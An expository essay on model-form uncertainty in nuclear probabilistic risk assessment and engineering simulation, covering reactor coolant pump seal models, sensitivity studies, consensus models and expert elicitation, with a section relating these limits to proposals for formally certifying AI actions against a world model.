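# Model-form uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment and engineering validation, and what it predicts for certifying AI actions

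## What model-form uncertainty is and where it arises

Model-form uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model has the right structure, as opposed to the right numbers in it. It arises wherever people must calculate something they cannot observe, such as how often a reactor core will overheat or whether a part will crack under a load nobody has yet applied. Nuclear risk analysts, who usually call it model uncertainty, and engineers who simulate physical systems on computers have dealt with it for decades. Some AI researchers now propose to certify an AI system's actions by mathematical proof about a model of the world, and such a proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate.

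The seals of a reactor coolant pump are a standard example. In a pressurised-water reactor, these pumps drive hot water through the core, and a stack of three seals around each pump's shaft keeps the water from escaping. The seals need constant cooling. If the plant loses the electricity or service water that provides it, the seals heat up, and nobody is sure how they will behave. They may hold, with a modest leak. Or the seal faces may pop open, or the O-rings (elastic rings that close the gaps) may soften and squeeze out of place, and the reactor then loses water when the systems that could replace it may have no power.

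US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff identified the problem in 1980. According to the NRC's *Closure of Generic Safety Issue 23, Reactor Coolant Pump Seal Failure* (2000), seals were then failing in normal operation at about ten times the rate that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive risk assessment of nuclear plants, had assumed for small-break loss-of-coolant accidents. Better seals brought that rate down, and the agency closed the issue without a new rule. But how the seals behave once cooling stops remained a matter of opinion. Plant owners could point to 24 pumps that had lost seal cooling without this kind of failure. NRC staff replied, in the safety evaluation printed with the Westinghouse Owners Group's *WOG 2000 Reactor Coolant Pump Seal Leakage Model for Westinghouse PWRs* (2003), that only six of those pumps had gone without cooling for more than ten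 minutes. The seals take about thirteen minutes to reach full reactor temperature. So analysts have to choose a model, and at the time of that evaluation different plants were using different ones. One model put the chance that an improved O-ring gives way after two hours at 0.5, and another put it at zero.

### How a risk assessment is built

The choice matters because the seal model's result is an input to a larger calculation, the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA estimates the frequency of accidents that a plant has never had, by breaking them into steps for which some evidence exists. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts first name the outcome to prevent, then list the initiating events that could lead to it, estimate how often each one occurs, and find the combinations of further failures that would turn an initiating event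 into that outcome.

Analysts draw those combinations as an event tree. It starts from the initiating event and forks at each plant system that has to respond, with one branch for success and one for failure, until every path ends in a safe recovery or a damaged core. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes a second diagram behind each fork, the fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the component failures that could cause it.

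Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid. The NRC, in its answers to common questions about PRA, uses an example frequency of 0.05 a year for this event, or once every 20 years on average. Two diesel generators should then start. If neither does, the seals lose their cooling. Suppose also that the core overheats if the seals then fail before the operators restore power. The remaining numbers in this example are invented.

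The fault tree supplies the probability that both generators fail. If each fails to start one time in twenty, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But a batch of bad fuel could stop both at once. An analyst who puts the probability of that at 0.0075 adds a branch to the fault tree, and the total rises to about 0.01, four times as much. With a further probability of 0.2 that the uncooled seals fail, the event tree has three ends:

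| Path after the loss of grid power | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, seals hold | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0004 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, seals fail | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001 | Core damage |

Each probability is conditional on what came earlier in the path, so the 0.2 is the chance that the seals fail given that they have no cooling. The last row amounts to one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation. A real PRA contains thousands of sequences from many initiating events, and the analyst adds up all those that end badly:

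core damage frequency = sum, over all damaging sequences, of (frequency of the initiating event × probability of the sequence that follows it)

The NRC counts an accident as core damage if it uncovers and heats the core enough that severe fuel damage is likely, on a scale that could harm people off the site if the radioactive material escaped. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material and Level 3 to health effects and economic losses, with larger uncertainties at each stage.

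If the value for the seals is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the result in the table becomes 2.5 in 10,000. If the value is zero, this imaginary plant has no way to damage its core. We can't use past accident counts to choose between these values because, as the NRC accepts, such accidents are too rare to validate a PRA against accident statistics. The NRC instead bases its confidence on component data, model reviews, inspections and operating experience.

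### Chance and lack of knowledge

The event tree's branches already represent the randomness in whether the generators start on a given night, but we may also not know whether 0.01 is the right probability. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, which the NRC issues as NUREG-1855 Revision 1, call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Learning more about the plant can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. The division is partly a convention. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, mention a classification from ecology that counts randomness itself as lack of knowledge, on the ground that a process looks random only to people who have too little information about it.

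Nuclear analysts further divide epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Bensi and colleagues trace this scheme to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of quantities in a model whose form the analyst takes as given. The usual model of a standby component assumes a constant failure rate, which the analyst estimates from the failures in a population of similar components. The estimate is imprecise because failures are rare and because maintenance records do not always show whether a fault would have stopped the component from working. The standard remedy is to replace the single value with a probability distribution that expresses a degree of belief. A computer then carries all such distributions through the trees to produce a distribution for the core damage frequency. If both generators take their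 failure probability from the same records, the computer must use the same draw for both each time. Separate draws would make the mean too low, because the average of a squared quantity is larger than the square of its average. This error matters because many NRC acceptance guidelines use the mean.

Drouin and colleagues define model uncertainty as existing where analysts could represent some aspect of the plant in several ways, "none of which is clearly more correct than another", and know that the choice affects the PRA. Sometimes the physics is poorly understood, as when cracks grow by a previously unseen mechanism. Sometimes data exist but come from conditions unlike those of the accident; an example in the guidance is the pump seals. With digital control systems, analysts may not know all the ways the equipment can fail.

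Uncertainty about a model may affect only one probability, as with the seals in the table, or it may affect the structure of the trees. For example, if analysts are not sure whether a cooling system needs one pump or two, the top of its fault tree is uncertain. Standard measures of component importance cannot explore that uncertainty because they take the tree's logic as fixed. In either case, analysts rarely put a probability distribution over rival models as they do over parameter values. They normally pick one model and then check whether another would have changed the decision.

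Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. The example above omits earthquakes, though one could cut the grid connection and wreck both generators together. An analyst who knows of such a gap can extend the PRA, or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item is too small to matter. This is harder for ageing equipment and the quality of a plant's organisation, which PRAs typically omit, because there is no agreed way to represent them. Calculation cannot help with failures that nobody has thought of, so regulators rely on safety margins, several independent layers of protection and monitoring of the plant's performance.

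The boundaries between these types are not sharp, and in practice analysts distinguish them mostly by how they handle them. Changing a parameter's value can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model, and to that extent, Drouin and colleagues concede, one can argue that "no precise distinction exists between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty". For example, a probability of zero for the squeezing out of O-rings looks like a parameter value, but in the Westinghouse Owners Group's seal model it reduces the event tree from seventeen sequences to five. The distinction between model and completeness uncertainty is also unclear. An early passage of the NRC guidance classes the exclusion of initiating events and accident sequences as model uncertainty, while its later definitions class risk contributors missing from the model as completeness uncertainty.

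A larger difficulty is that the definition of model uncertainty depends on disagreement. If every analyst uses the same wrong model, there is hardly any model uncertainty by this definition. The guidance even allows a published, peer-reviewed and widely adopted "consensus model" to settle the matter for a given regulatory use. Bensi and colleagues add a second sense of the term, the difference between what a model predicts and what happens. That difference exists whether or not anyone has proposed a better model, and engineers who build simulations focus mainly on it.

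### Verification and validation in engineering simulation

A US National Academies committee studying the mathematical foundations of simulation divided the work of checking a simulation into verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Suppose an engineer wants to know how hot a pump seal becomes twenty minutes after its cooling stops. She begins with a mathematical model, the equations for heat flow. Nobody can solve these exactly for a part of that shape, so she uses a computational model, a program that divides the seal into small cells and solves approximate equations for them. This leaves two gaps, one between the program and the original equations and one between those equations and the real seal.

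Verification examines how well the program solves the equations. In code verification, engineers check that the program carries out the intended algorithms by running it on problems with known solutions. In solution verification, they estimate how accurately the algorithms solve the equations in the case at hand, often by making the cells smaller and seeing how much the answer changes. Neither gives certainty. The committee observes that even when a complex code behaves as expected in a great many tests, nobody can prove that it has no algorithmic errors. The same simulation can also give the average stress in a part quite accurately and the maximum stress badly, so engineers have to name the quantity they care about before they can say anything about its error.

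Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. The engineer heats a real seal on a test rig, measures its temperature and compares it with the model's prediction. The result is the size of the difference, not a pass or fail, and how small it must be depends on what she needs the answer for. An error in the numerical solution may cancel an error in the equations, so the prediction can match the measurement even though the solution and the equations are both wrong. An engineer who skips verification therefore cannot learn much from validation.

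Uncertainty quantification combines uncertain input values, natural variability, numerical error and the error of the model itself into one statement about the real quantity, perhaps a range or a probability distribution. The first two closely resemble parameter and aleatory uncertainty in a PRA. The last is model-form uncertainty, which statisticians treat as "model discrepancy". It is by far the hardest to estimate, because the evidence for it comes from whatever tests the engineers were able to run. If those tests are not a reliable guide to the new case, the committee sees little rigorous basis for quantifying the uncertainty at all.

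### Formal verification and the proposal for AI

Computer scientists use the word "verification" differently, for a mathematical proof, by a person or a program, that a system meets a specification. This is called formal verification. For example, the controller of a road crossing must never give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. The model lists every state the controller can be in and every move between states, and the specification forbids any reachable state with two green lights. A proof covers all possible sequences of moves, while a test covers only a sample. The result is a yes or a no, whereas the engineer who verifies her heat code gets an estimate of an error.

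This difference hardly matters for model form, though, because both kinds of verification establish something only relative to a model. The heat code may solve its equations to six decimal places while the equations leave out the steam that forms between the seal faces. The proof about the crossing may be flawless, and a short circuit that the model does not contain can still light both green lamps. Somebody has to show separately that the model is true enough of the world. Simulation engineers call this validation and run experiments to do it. A formal proof includes the model's accuracy among its assumptions, and the proof is valid whether or not anybody has checked those assumptions.

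Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs of this kind to the behaviour of AI systems. Their scheme has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Where a full proof is out of reach, the certificate may instead bound the probability of a violation. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and they name aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices as products that already have to meet the sort of standard they want for AI. The nuclear and engineering record is therefore a reasonable place to look for the problems such a certificate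 will meet. They acknowledge that the world model could be wrong, but reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But they also require the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. A nuclear analyst would recognise this as a demand for completeness, and would have no way to calculate how far a model falls short of it when it omits something nobody has thought of.

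## Sensitivity studies and agreed models in nuclear regulation

A regulator seldom needs to know which of two rival models is right, because both may lead to the same decision. Suppose the owner of an American nuclear plant wants permission to keep a diesel generator out of service longer for repairs. The owner calculates how this would change the core damage frequency and compares the result with an acceptance guideline, which limits the frequency, its increase, or both. The NRC then wants to know whether another reasonable model would put the result over the limit. To find out, analysts recalculate the result with a different assumption or model. This is called a sensitivity study.

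The American standard for PRAs requires analysts to identify sources of model uncertainty and describe their effects, but it does not specify how. Drouin and colleagues provide a procedure in NUREG-1855 Revision 1. The industry counterpart is *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry. EPRI coordinated its guidance with the NRC's under a formal agreement.

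### Finding the doubts that matter

The analyst begins by listing the choices in the PRA that another analyst could have made differently. She finds them by checking how each requirement of the PRA standard was met. EPRI publishes generic lists she can start from, and she adds items specific to her plant. For each item, she records which part of the PRA it affects, what she assumed, how the result would change under another assumption, and whether her assumption is conservative, meaning that it tends to overstate the risk.

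Most of the remaining work is shortening the list. If the proposed change affects a diesel generator, which matters mainly in accidents that begin with a loss of grid power, analysts can set aside doubts about other accidents, unless the guideline also limits the plant's total risk. They can also set aside doubts covered by a consensus model. But the change may add new doubts. If the owner wants to relax the special quality requirements on less important equipment, analysts have to estimate how much less reliable that equipment will become, and Drouin and colleagues know of no accepted model for estimating this.

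The cheapest test of a remaining doubt is to assume the worst. If the doubt concerns a single event in the trees, the analyst sets that event's probability to 1 and sees how far the core damage frequency rises:

risk achievement worth = core damage frequency with the event certain ÷ core damage frequency as first calculated

In an example from the guidance, a plant has a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year and may not exceed 5 in 100,000, so the largest tolerable ratio is 5/3, or about 1.7. If an event's ratio is lower than that, no choice of model for that event alone can push the plant over the limit, and the analyst can set the event aside without knowing the rival models. If the same uncertainty affects several events, such as several similar valves sticking, she has to set all their probabilities to 1 together and recalculate, because the joint ratio is not the sum of the separate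 ones.

An event that fails this test is only potentially important, since few things are certain to fail. The analyst next tries defensible alternatives. For example, if she took a plant's battery life from a cautious licensing rule, she might lengthen it by half. If she assumed that operators would switch off unneeded equipment to save the batteries, she might halve it in case they fail to. Analysts also commonly multiply a doubtful value by 2, 5 or 10, though Drouin and colleagues want analysts to justify the factor.

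Convention partly determines how much support an alternative needs before the owner has to consider it. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, as quoted by EPRI, counts an alternative as reasonable if it has a plausible physical basis and "some precedent", such as use by other analysts. The search for alternatives need not be exhaustive. EPRI's own definition is stricter, requiring broad acceptance among specialists and a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption being replaced. So if detailed calculations show that a room stays cool enough for a component to survive, the owner can ignore a suggestion, made without a strong argument, that the component fails anyway. But if the analyst guessed a failure probability of 0.5 and the result matters, she should also try 1.

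A source of model uncertainty is "key" if a credible alternative makes the result reach or exceed the guideline. If the result already does, the owner must treat every relevant source that worsens it as key.

### The pump seals with numbers

Suppose, for example, that a plant loses cooling to its reactor coolant pump seals 0.001 times a year, and that the backup injection pumps, which could replace water leaking from the reactor, fail with probability 0.05. The core overheats if both the injection and the seals fail. These figures and those below are invented.

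frequency of core damage = 0.001 × 0.05 × probability that the seals fail

The owner used a model of the seals that gives a failure probability of 0.02, but another model gives 0.2. Suppose also that the NRC would accept a frequency of up to 5 in a million a year for this sequence.

| Assumption about the seals | Probability of failure | Core damage per year | Against the limit of 5 in a million |
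|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.02 | 1 in a million | Below |
| Break-even value | 0.1 | 5 in a million | At the limit |
| Second model | 0.2 | 10 in a million (1 in 100,000) | Above |
| Certain failure | 1 | 50 in a million | Above |

The last row shows that the analyst cannot dismiss the doubt by assuming the worst. She then works backwards from the limit and finds that the decision changes if the probability of seal failure exceeds 0.1. Judging whether it could exceed 0.1 is easier than estimating its true value. If the second model has a sound basis, values above 0.1 are credible and the choice of seal model is key.

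With a different limit, the same disagreement about the seals would not affect the decision. The guidance's example plant has a total of 3 in 100,000 and a limit of 5 in 100,000. For the same sequence at that plant, switching to the second model would add 0.9 in 100,000, bringing the total to 3.9 in 100,000, which is still acceptable.

At no point does the analyst say how likely each model is to be right, although some studies do attach weights to rival models.

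Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, regulators assess a permanent change to a plant's licence by plotting the increase in core damage frequency against the total, on a chart with acceptable and unacceptable regions. Uncertainty about the existing plant can affect both quantities, while uncertainty that arises only from the proposed change affects just the increase. Checking the two quantities separately can miss an unacceptable combination.

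### What the owner and the regulator do about a key source

A request can still be approved when it has a key source of uncertainty. Drouin and colleagues say the owner can narrow the request so that it no longer involves the doubtful part of the plant, replace a crude assumption with a better analysis, add what the NRC calls compensatory measures, or promise to monitor how the equipment performs.

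In the seal example, the owner could pay for research on the seals or improve the backup injection so that it fails with probability 0.02 instead of 0.05. With that improvement, the second model gives 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 4 in a million, which is under the limit. The plant would then be acceptable whichever model is right, even without research on the seals.

Compensatory measures need the same care as the original model. A fire watch, a person posted to look out for fires, can make up for a faulty fire barrier if the likely fires grow slowly, but is useless against a high-energy electrical arc, which does its damage at once. Monitoring helps where no predictive model exists. An owner who relaxes the quality requirements on some equipment can assume that it becomes less reliable by a certain factor, show that the plant could tolerate this, and then count failures to check that factor. This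 is the only remedy in which someone later compares the assumption with what happens. But it requires failures frequent enough to count, so it could confirm the reliability of a pump that starts every month, but not how seals behave in an accident that may never occur.

Drouin and colleagues describe a hypothetical request, worked through by EPRI, to let a heat-removal system at a boiling-water reactor stay out of service for seven days instead of three. The first results could exceed the guidelines. The analysts then removed some demonstrable pessimism from the fire analysis and added compensatory measures, which brought the results within the guidelines. They added further measures where alternative models still gave problematic results. Each step is legitimate, but an owner has a strong motive to look for pessimism in an analysis that fails and a much weaker one to look for optimism in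 one that passes.

The NRC's staff are supposed to supply the second motive. They check whether the owner has listed the right sources of uncertainty, tested them correctly and justified the outcome, and they can reject the request if not. Their scrutiny depends on how the result compares with the guideline. If the mean is below the guideline by a factor of about ten or more, they generally accept a qualitative argument that model uncertainty does not matter and do not audit the PRA. If the result is close to the guideline, they expect compensatory measures and will probably audit. If it is well over, they typically reject the request unless the change reduces the plant's overall risk.

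The mean comes from the model that the owner chose, which is awkward because that choice then affects how closely the staff examine it. Suppose the limit in the seal example were 1 in 100,000. The first model's result would be ten times lower than the limit and get a light review, while the second model's result would be at the limit and get an audit. The staff would see the seals on the owner's list in either case.

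### Consensus models

An analyst can also remove a doubt from the list without testing it by using a consensus model. Such a model must be published, peer reviewed and widely adopted by "an appropriate stakeholder group". For a regulatory decision, the NRC must also have used or accepted the model for that kind of application, because a model may be good enough for one purpose but not another. Long-standing professional practices can also qualify, such as the assumption that initiating events occur at random at a constant average rate.

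The owner then has no duty to consider alternatives, because the NRC's definition of model uncertainty depends on disagreement. Drouin and colleagues accept that a consensus model is uncertain, but they attribute the remaining uncertainty to its parameters. An analyst using a consensus seal model might therefore put a probability distribution around a failure probability of 0.2, but she would not have to ask whether the seals could fail by a mechanism the model omits.

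A problem can have several consensus models. For example, analysts may use either of two standard methods, Multiple Greek Letter or Alpha, to estimate how often a single cause disables several similar components. To qualify, such models should give similar results. If they do not, as with two seal models that differ by a factor of ten, they cannot all be consensus models, and the analyst has to go back to sensitivity studies.

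In the guidance, Drouin and colleagues use the real pump seals as a standard example of model uncertainty, but they also list the Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering seal models as examples of consensus models. As evidence of consensus on the Westinghouse model, they cite the NRC's 2003 safety evaluation. Such a document doesn't change how a seal behaves, so "consensus" here describes a model's standing with the regulator and the industry.

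Whether agreement is evidence that a model is true depends on how people came to agree. A shared mistake is unlikely if several teams arrive at the same model using separate data and methods. But when plant owners adopt a model because the NRC accepts it, further adoptions add no evidence. The definition does not distinguish between these cases. There was little independent evidence about the seals because so few pumps had gone without cooling for long. Publication and peer review are better signs than wide use because they give critics something specific to examine and dispute. The rule about similar results is a weaker check than it appears, since two models fitted to the same few events will tend to agree even if both are wrong.

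The practical case for consensus models is stronger. EPRI describes the NRC as using PRA in ways that promote consistency, predictability and efficiency, and an agreed model helps with all three. When plants used different seal models, an owner could make a plant look safer by changing models. A common model makes plants comparable and lets NRC staff examine the physics thoroughly once, instead of revisiting it with every request. Many consensus models are also somewhat conservative, so their errors should overstate the risk more often than they understate it.

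All this would be true of a model that is only roughly right, so it justifies using the model but gives little indication of how much to believe it. The drawback is that every plant using the model shares any error in it, and no owner has a regulatory reason to look for that error. The category is also loosely defined. When the NRC issued the revised guidance in 2017, there was no agreed list of consensus models and no formal process for making one. EPRI had compiled a list of candidates, but the NRC had not reviewed it.

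### How much remains open

A two-day meeting that the NRC and EPRI held in 2012 gives an idea of how many modelling questions lack an agreed answer. Specialists raised 133 issues in four areas: fires inside the plant, earthquakes, accidents at low power or during shutdown, and what happens after the core is damaged (Level 2). The NRC and EPRI's *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) sorts these issues by type. One type, "level of detail", covers simplifications that an analyst could remove with more work.

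| Area | Model | Completeness | Level of detail | Parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fire | 22 | 9 | 21 | 7 | 59 |
| Earthquakes | 13 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 22 |
| Low power and shutdown | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 22 |
| Level 2 | 27 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 68 | 18 | 33 | 14 | 133 |

About half the issues are model uncertainties, and so are 28 of the 49 that the summary table ranks as highly significant. Only 14 concern parameters, the one type for which analysts have mature mathematical methods. The organisers had asked the speakers to concentrate on model uncertainty, so these proportions do not represent PRA as a whole. The rankings were subjective and the tallies are rough. The summary table ranks four earthquake issues as high, but the body of the same document ranks them as medium or medium to low. Classifying the issues also took judgement. The effect of a weak flow of water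 onto a damaged core was classed as a completeness uncertainty, although NRC and EPRI note that it could have counted as model or parameter uncertainty.

The individual issues are more informative than the totals. Fire analysts often assume that an electrical fire takes 12 minutes to grow, whatever its size. They usually assume that a cable fails as soon as its surroundings reach a certain temperature, although tests show that most cables last 30 minutes or more in a damaging fire. Allowing for the time a cable takes to heat up could lower the estimated risk by a factor of two or more, and allowing 20 extra minutes for fighting the fire could change it by a factor of more than five. For accidents after core damage, analysts have no consistent way to estimate how operators behave, including their reluctance to take any step that directly releases radioactive material. Some steps also reduce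 one danger but increase another. For example, spraying water inside the containment building lowers the pressure but makes a hydrogen fire more likely.

### What sensitivity studies miss

A sensitivity study can only test alternatives that somebody has thought of, and the rules exclude some of those by requiring precedent or broad acceptance. This restriction is reasonable because an owner who had to answer every conceivable objection would never finish. But it means a study can omit the correct model, either because nobody has proposed it or because it has only one advocate and so would not qualify under EPRI's definition.

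Assuming the worst avoids this difficulty where it works. Setting the probability of seal failure to 1 covers every theory of how the seals behave, including theories that nobody has proposed. The NRC uses the same idea, under the name bounding analysis, for risks that a PRA leaves out. The analyst takes the worst credible outcome at the highest credible frequency and shows that even this adds little risk. Drouin and colleagues do not count an analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches across as bounding, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. They also cannot define a bound as, say, the 95th percentile of the risk, since an analyst would need the full calculation to find that percentile. The accident sequences that an analyst drops may together contribute no more than 5 per cent of the core damage frequency from the hazard, which stops anyone from splitting a large risk into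 pieces small enough to discard.

Even so, "credible" means believable to relevant experts on a sound technical basis. The reliability of a bound on an omitted hazard therefore depends on how well those experts judge the worst that could happen. The bound on the seals is firmer because a probability cannot exceed 1.

A second weakness is that testing one doubt at a time can miss interactions. Suppose the seals might fail with probability 0.08 instead of 0.02, and the backup injection with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05. Either change alone raises the sequence to 4 in a million, under the limit of 5, so an analyst who tests them separately would call both harmless. Together they raise it to 16 in a million. Drouin and colleagues therefore tell analysts to group doubts that bear on the same accidents. For example, many diesel generators need battery power to start, so operators have to restart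 a failed one before the batteries run down. The batteries last longer if the same operators have switched off unneeded equipment. An error about how people perform under stress would affect the estimates for both tasks.

The analyst chooses the groups by judgement, and there are too many to try them all, since ten doubts with one alternative each allow 1,023 combinations besides the original. Assuming the worst doesn't help much. If the seals and the injection both fail for certain, the sequence has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, which is 200 times the limit, but the analyst still can't tell from this whether a credible combination would exceed the limit.

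Doubts about the logic of the trees are harder still to assess, because risk achievement worth, like other importance measures, is calculated with that logic fixed. The analyst has to rebuild the trees for each alternative and recalculate, which can take a lot of work. If the doubt concerns only the later part of a sequence, the analyst can instead use the frequency of the earlier part as an upper limit. In the seal example, cooling and injection fail together 5 times in 100,000 years, so core damage by this route cannot be more frequent than that, however the seals behave. This limit does not hold if the alternative model introduces a new way for the accident to begin.

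Finally, a conservative assumption can hide an increase in risk. When analysts have not calculated how equipment performs in a room that has lost its cooling, an accepted practice is to assume that it fails. This overstates the plant's total risk. Suppose the owner then asks to maintain that equipment less often. The PRA already counts the equipment as failed in accidents where the room loses its cooling, so making it less reliable does not raise the calculated risk from those accidents. If the equipment would in fact have survived the heat, the change does increase the risk, but the PRA result will not include that increase. A pessimistic assumption about one hazard can also make the others look unimportant by comparison. Drouin and colleagues therefore ask owners to report the result for each hazard as well as the sum, and EPRI reminds analysts that a reasonable alternative assumption may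 lower the calculated risk as well as raise it.

The NRC also requires a change to preserve the plant's safety margins and layers of protection. This makes sensitivity studies hard to judge by their results, because if a plant runs safely for years after the NRC approves a change, the margins may be the reason.

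## Expert elicitation and the weighting of rival models

A sensitivity study shows the result under each rival model, but not how likely each model is to be right. That is enough when only one model, such as that of a pump seal, is in doubt. A PRA that depends on dozens of disputed models would produce too many results for anyone to use, so analysts sometimes give each model a weight between 0 and 1, based on expert opinion, and combine the results.

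In the earlier seal example, one model put the core damage frequency at 1 in a million a year and the other at 10 in a million, against a limit of 5. If experts give the first model a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the mean is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in a million

This mean is well under the limit, but neither model predicts it, and reporting it alone hides that one of them predicts a breach. The second model's weight could rise to 0.44 before the mean reached 5. So a plant judged by its mean could pass even if experts gave almost even odds to a model under which it fails. It therefore matters a lot where the weights come from and what they mean.

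### Experts inside a risk assessment

The NRC used expert judgment on a large scale in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants. It convened panels of specialists on questions that neither data nor computer codes could settle, including how the pump seals behave. Each expert gave a probability distribution, and the analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights. A computer then ran each plant's assessment roughly two hundred times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. Some of these inputs determined which of the rival physical models a run used. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two seal models, about 180 of 200 runs would use the first and 20 the second. The results would include a separate cluster at 10 in a million, which readers could not see if the analyst reported only the mean.

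*Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes*, by Goossens and Cooke, describes a later project that built on this procedure. In 1991 the NRC and the European Commission began a joint study of two computer codes that estimate the harm from a release of radioactive material. Previous studies had taken their probability distributions mostly from the people who wrote the codes. This one put a total of 1,920 questions to eight panels of outside specialists, on subjects from the spread of the plume to late health effects.

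The experts first met for training in probability and to go through the questions. They then had six to ten weeks to prepare their answers, using any model they liked. For each quantity they wrote down their reasons and gave three values, chosen so that they thought the true value had a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of being lower. Most panels met again to compare approaches without revealing their numbers. Each expert then settled the figures in a private session with a probability specialist and a subject specialist.

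The organisers asked only about quantities that somebody could in principle measure, such as the concentration of the material at five distances downwind in given weather. They did not ask for the codes' inputs directly, because many of these are constants in a fitted formula, and an expert who rejects the formula cannot sensibly estimate its constants. Experts with different models can all estimate a concentration, and their disagreement about the model shows up as a spread in their estimates. But the analysts had to convert these estimates back into inputs for the existing codes, so an expert's doubts about a formula could widen the range of its constants but could not lead to a different formula.

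### Two studies of the same earthquakes

A dispute over earthquakes showed how much the handling of experts can matter. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. It needs a model of the earthquake sources (where earthquakes occur, how often and how large) and a model of the ground motion each earthquake would produce at the site. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so both models rely heavily on judgment there.

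In 1989 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and EPRI, working for the power companies, published separate seismic hazard studies covering many of the same eastern plants. NUREG-1150 used both sets of results for two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The mean frequency of core damage from earthquakes was about five times as high with Livermore's results as with EPRI's at Surry, and about 25 times as high at Peach Bottom. The medians differed considerably less.

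When means differ much more than medians, a few extreme opinions may be responsible. Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to one of its five ground-motion experts, particularly for plants built on rock. Suppose four experts each estimate that some level of shaking occurs once in a million years, and the fifth estimates 46 times. If all five are weighted equally, the median is 1 but the mean is 10, and the fifth expert's estimate contributes 92 per cent of that mean.

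The two studies' programs gave similar results when given the same inputs, so the disagreement came from the inputs, especially how uncertain the experts were about the rate of earthquakes. In some cases EPRI's model included no earthquakes above magnitude 5 in the zone containing the plant, and in a quiet region that zone strongly affects the estimated hazard. Livermore later consulted its experts again, using a revised elicitation, and the estimates that the NRC published in 1993 were considerably lower.

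The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI meanwhile sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC, now also the name of its method). After four years of work, the committee published *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reports that the committee attributed the conflict between the two studies to differences in how they had elicited and combined their experts' views. The committee therefore proposed a procedure as the remedy. A panel that reviewed the recommendations noted in the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions* that they dealt mainly with eliciting and aggregating expert opinion, and much less with how to calculate the hazard from it.

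### How a SSHAC study works

Hanks and colleagues describe conventional elicitation as extracting probabilities that experts already have in their minds. SSHAC assumed that the experts still had much to learn. Even a leading seismologist may know little about rivals' models, or about which features of a model affect the calculated hazard. The experts therefore spend much of a SSHAC study questioning each other.

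There are four levels of study. The current rules are in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

| Level | Who builds the hazard model | Contact with other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team working from existing data and publications | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team | The team contacts specialists individually |
| 3 | A larger team, usually five or more people for each topic | Specialists present and defend their work at workshops |
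| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each building a model of its own | The same workshops, with a facilitator who also combines the separate models |

Each participant has a defined role. Proponents argue for a particular model, often their own, while resource experts present data without taking sides. Evaluators examine all the data and models, and integrators, usually the same people, then build a model that represents the reasonable interpretations and their uncertainty. An evaluator may temporarily act as a proponent, but must announce the change and afterwards judge that model as critically as any other. Hanks and colleagues observe that scientists who made their names by proving others wrong do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators.

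At the first workshop of a Level 3 or 4 study, participants identify the questions that matter most to the hazard and the data that bear on them. At the second, proponents defend rival models under questioning. The evaluators then build preliminary models, and analysts calculate the hazard from them to see which choices affect it most. At the third workshop, a peer review panel that has followed the study from the start challenges these models, and the evaluators revise them before the final calculation.

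Several of the rules are meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Experts who learn early that their model gives a hazard above what a plant's design allows may adjust the model without meaning to. The NRC therefore suggests showing early results only relative to a base case. It also advises teams not to document their preliminary models in detail, because people are reluctant to abandon what they have spent weeks writing up. The drawback is that an outsider reading the final report can't easily tell which experts changed their minds, or whether they were swayed by an argument or a forceful colleague.

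The reviewers must confirm that the team considered the relevant models and justified its choices. They don't have to agree with the weights.

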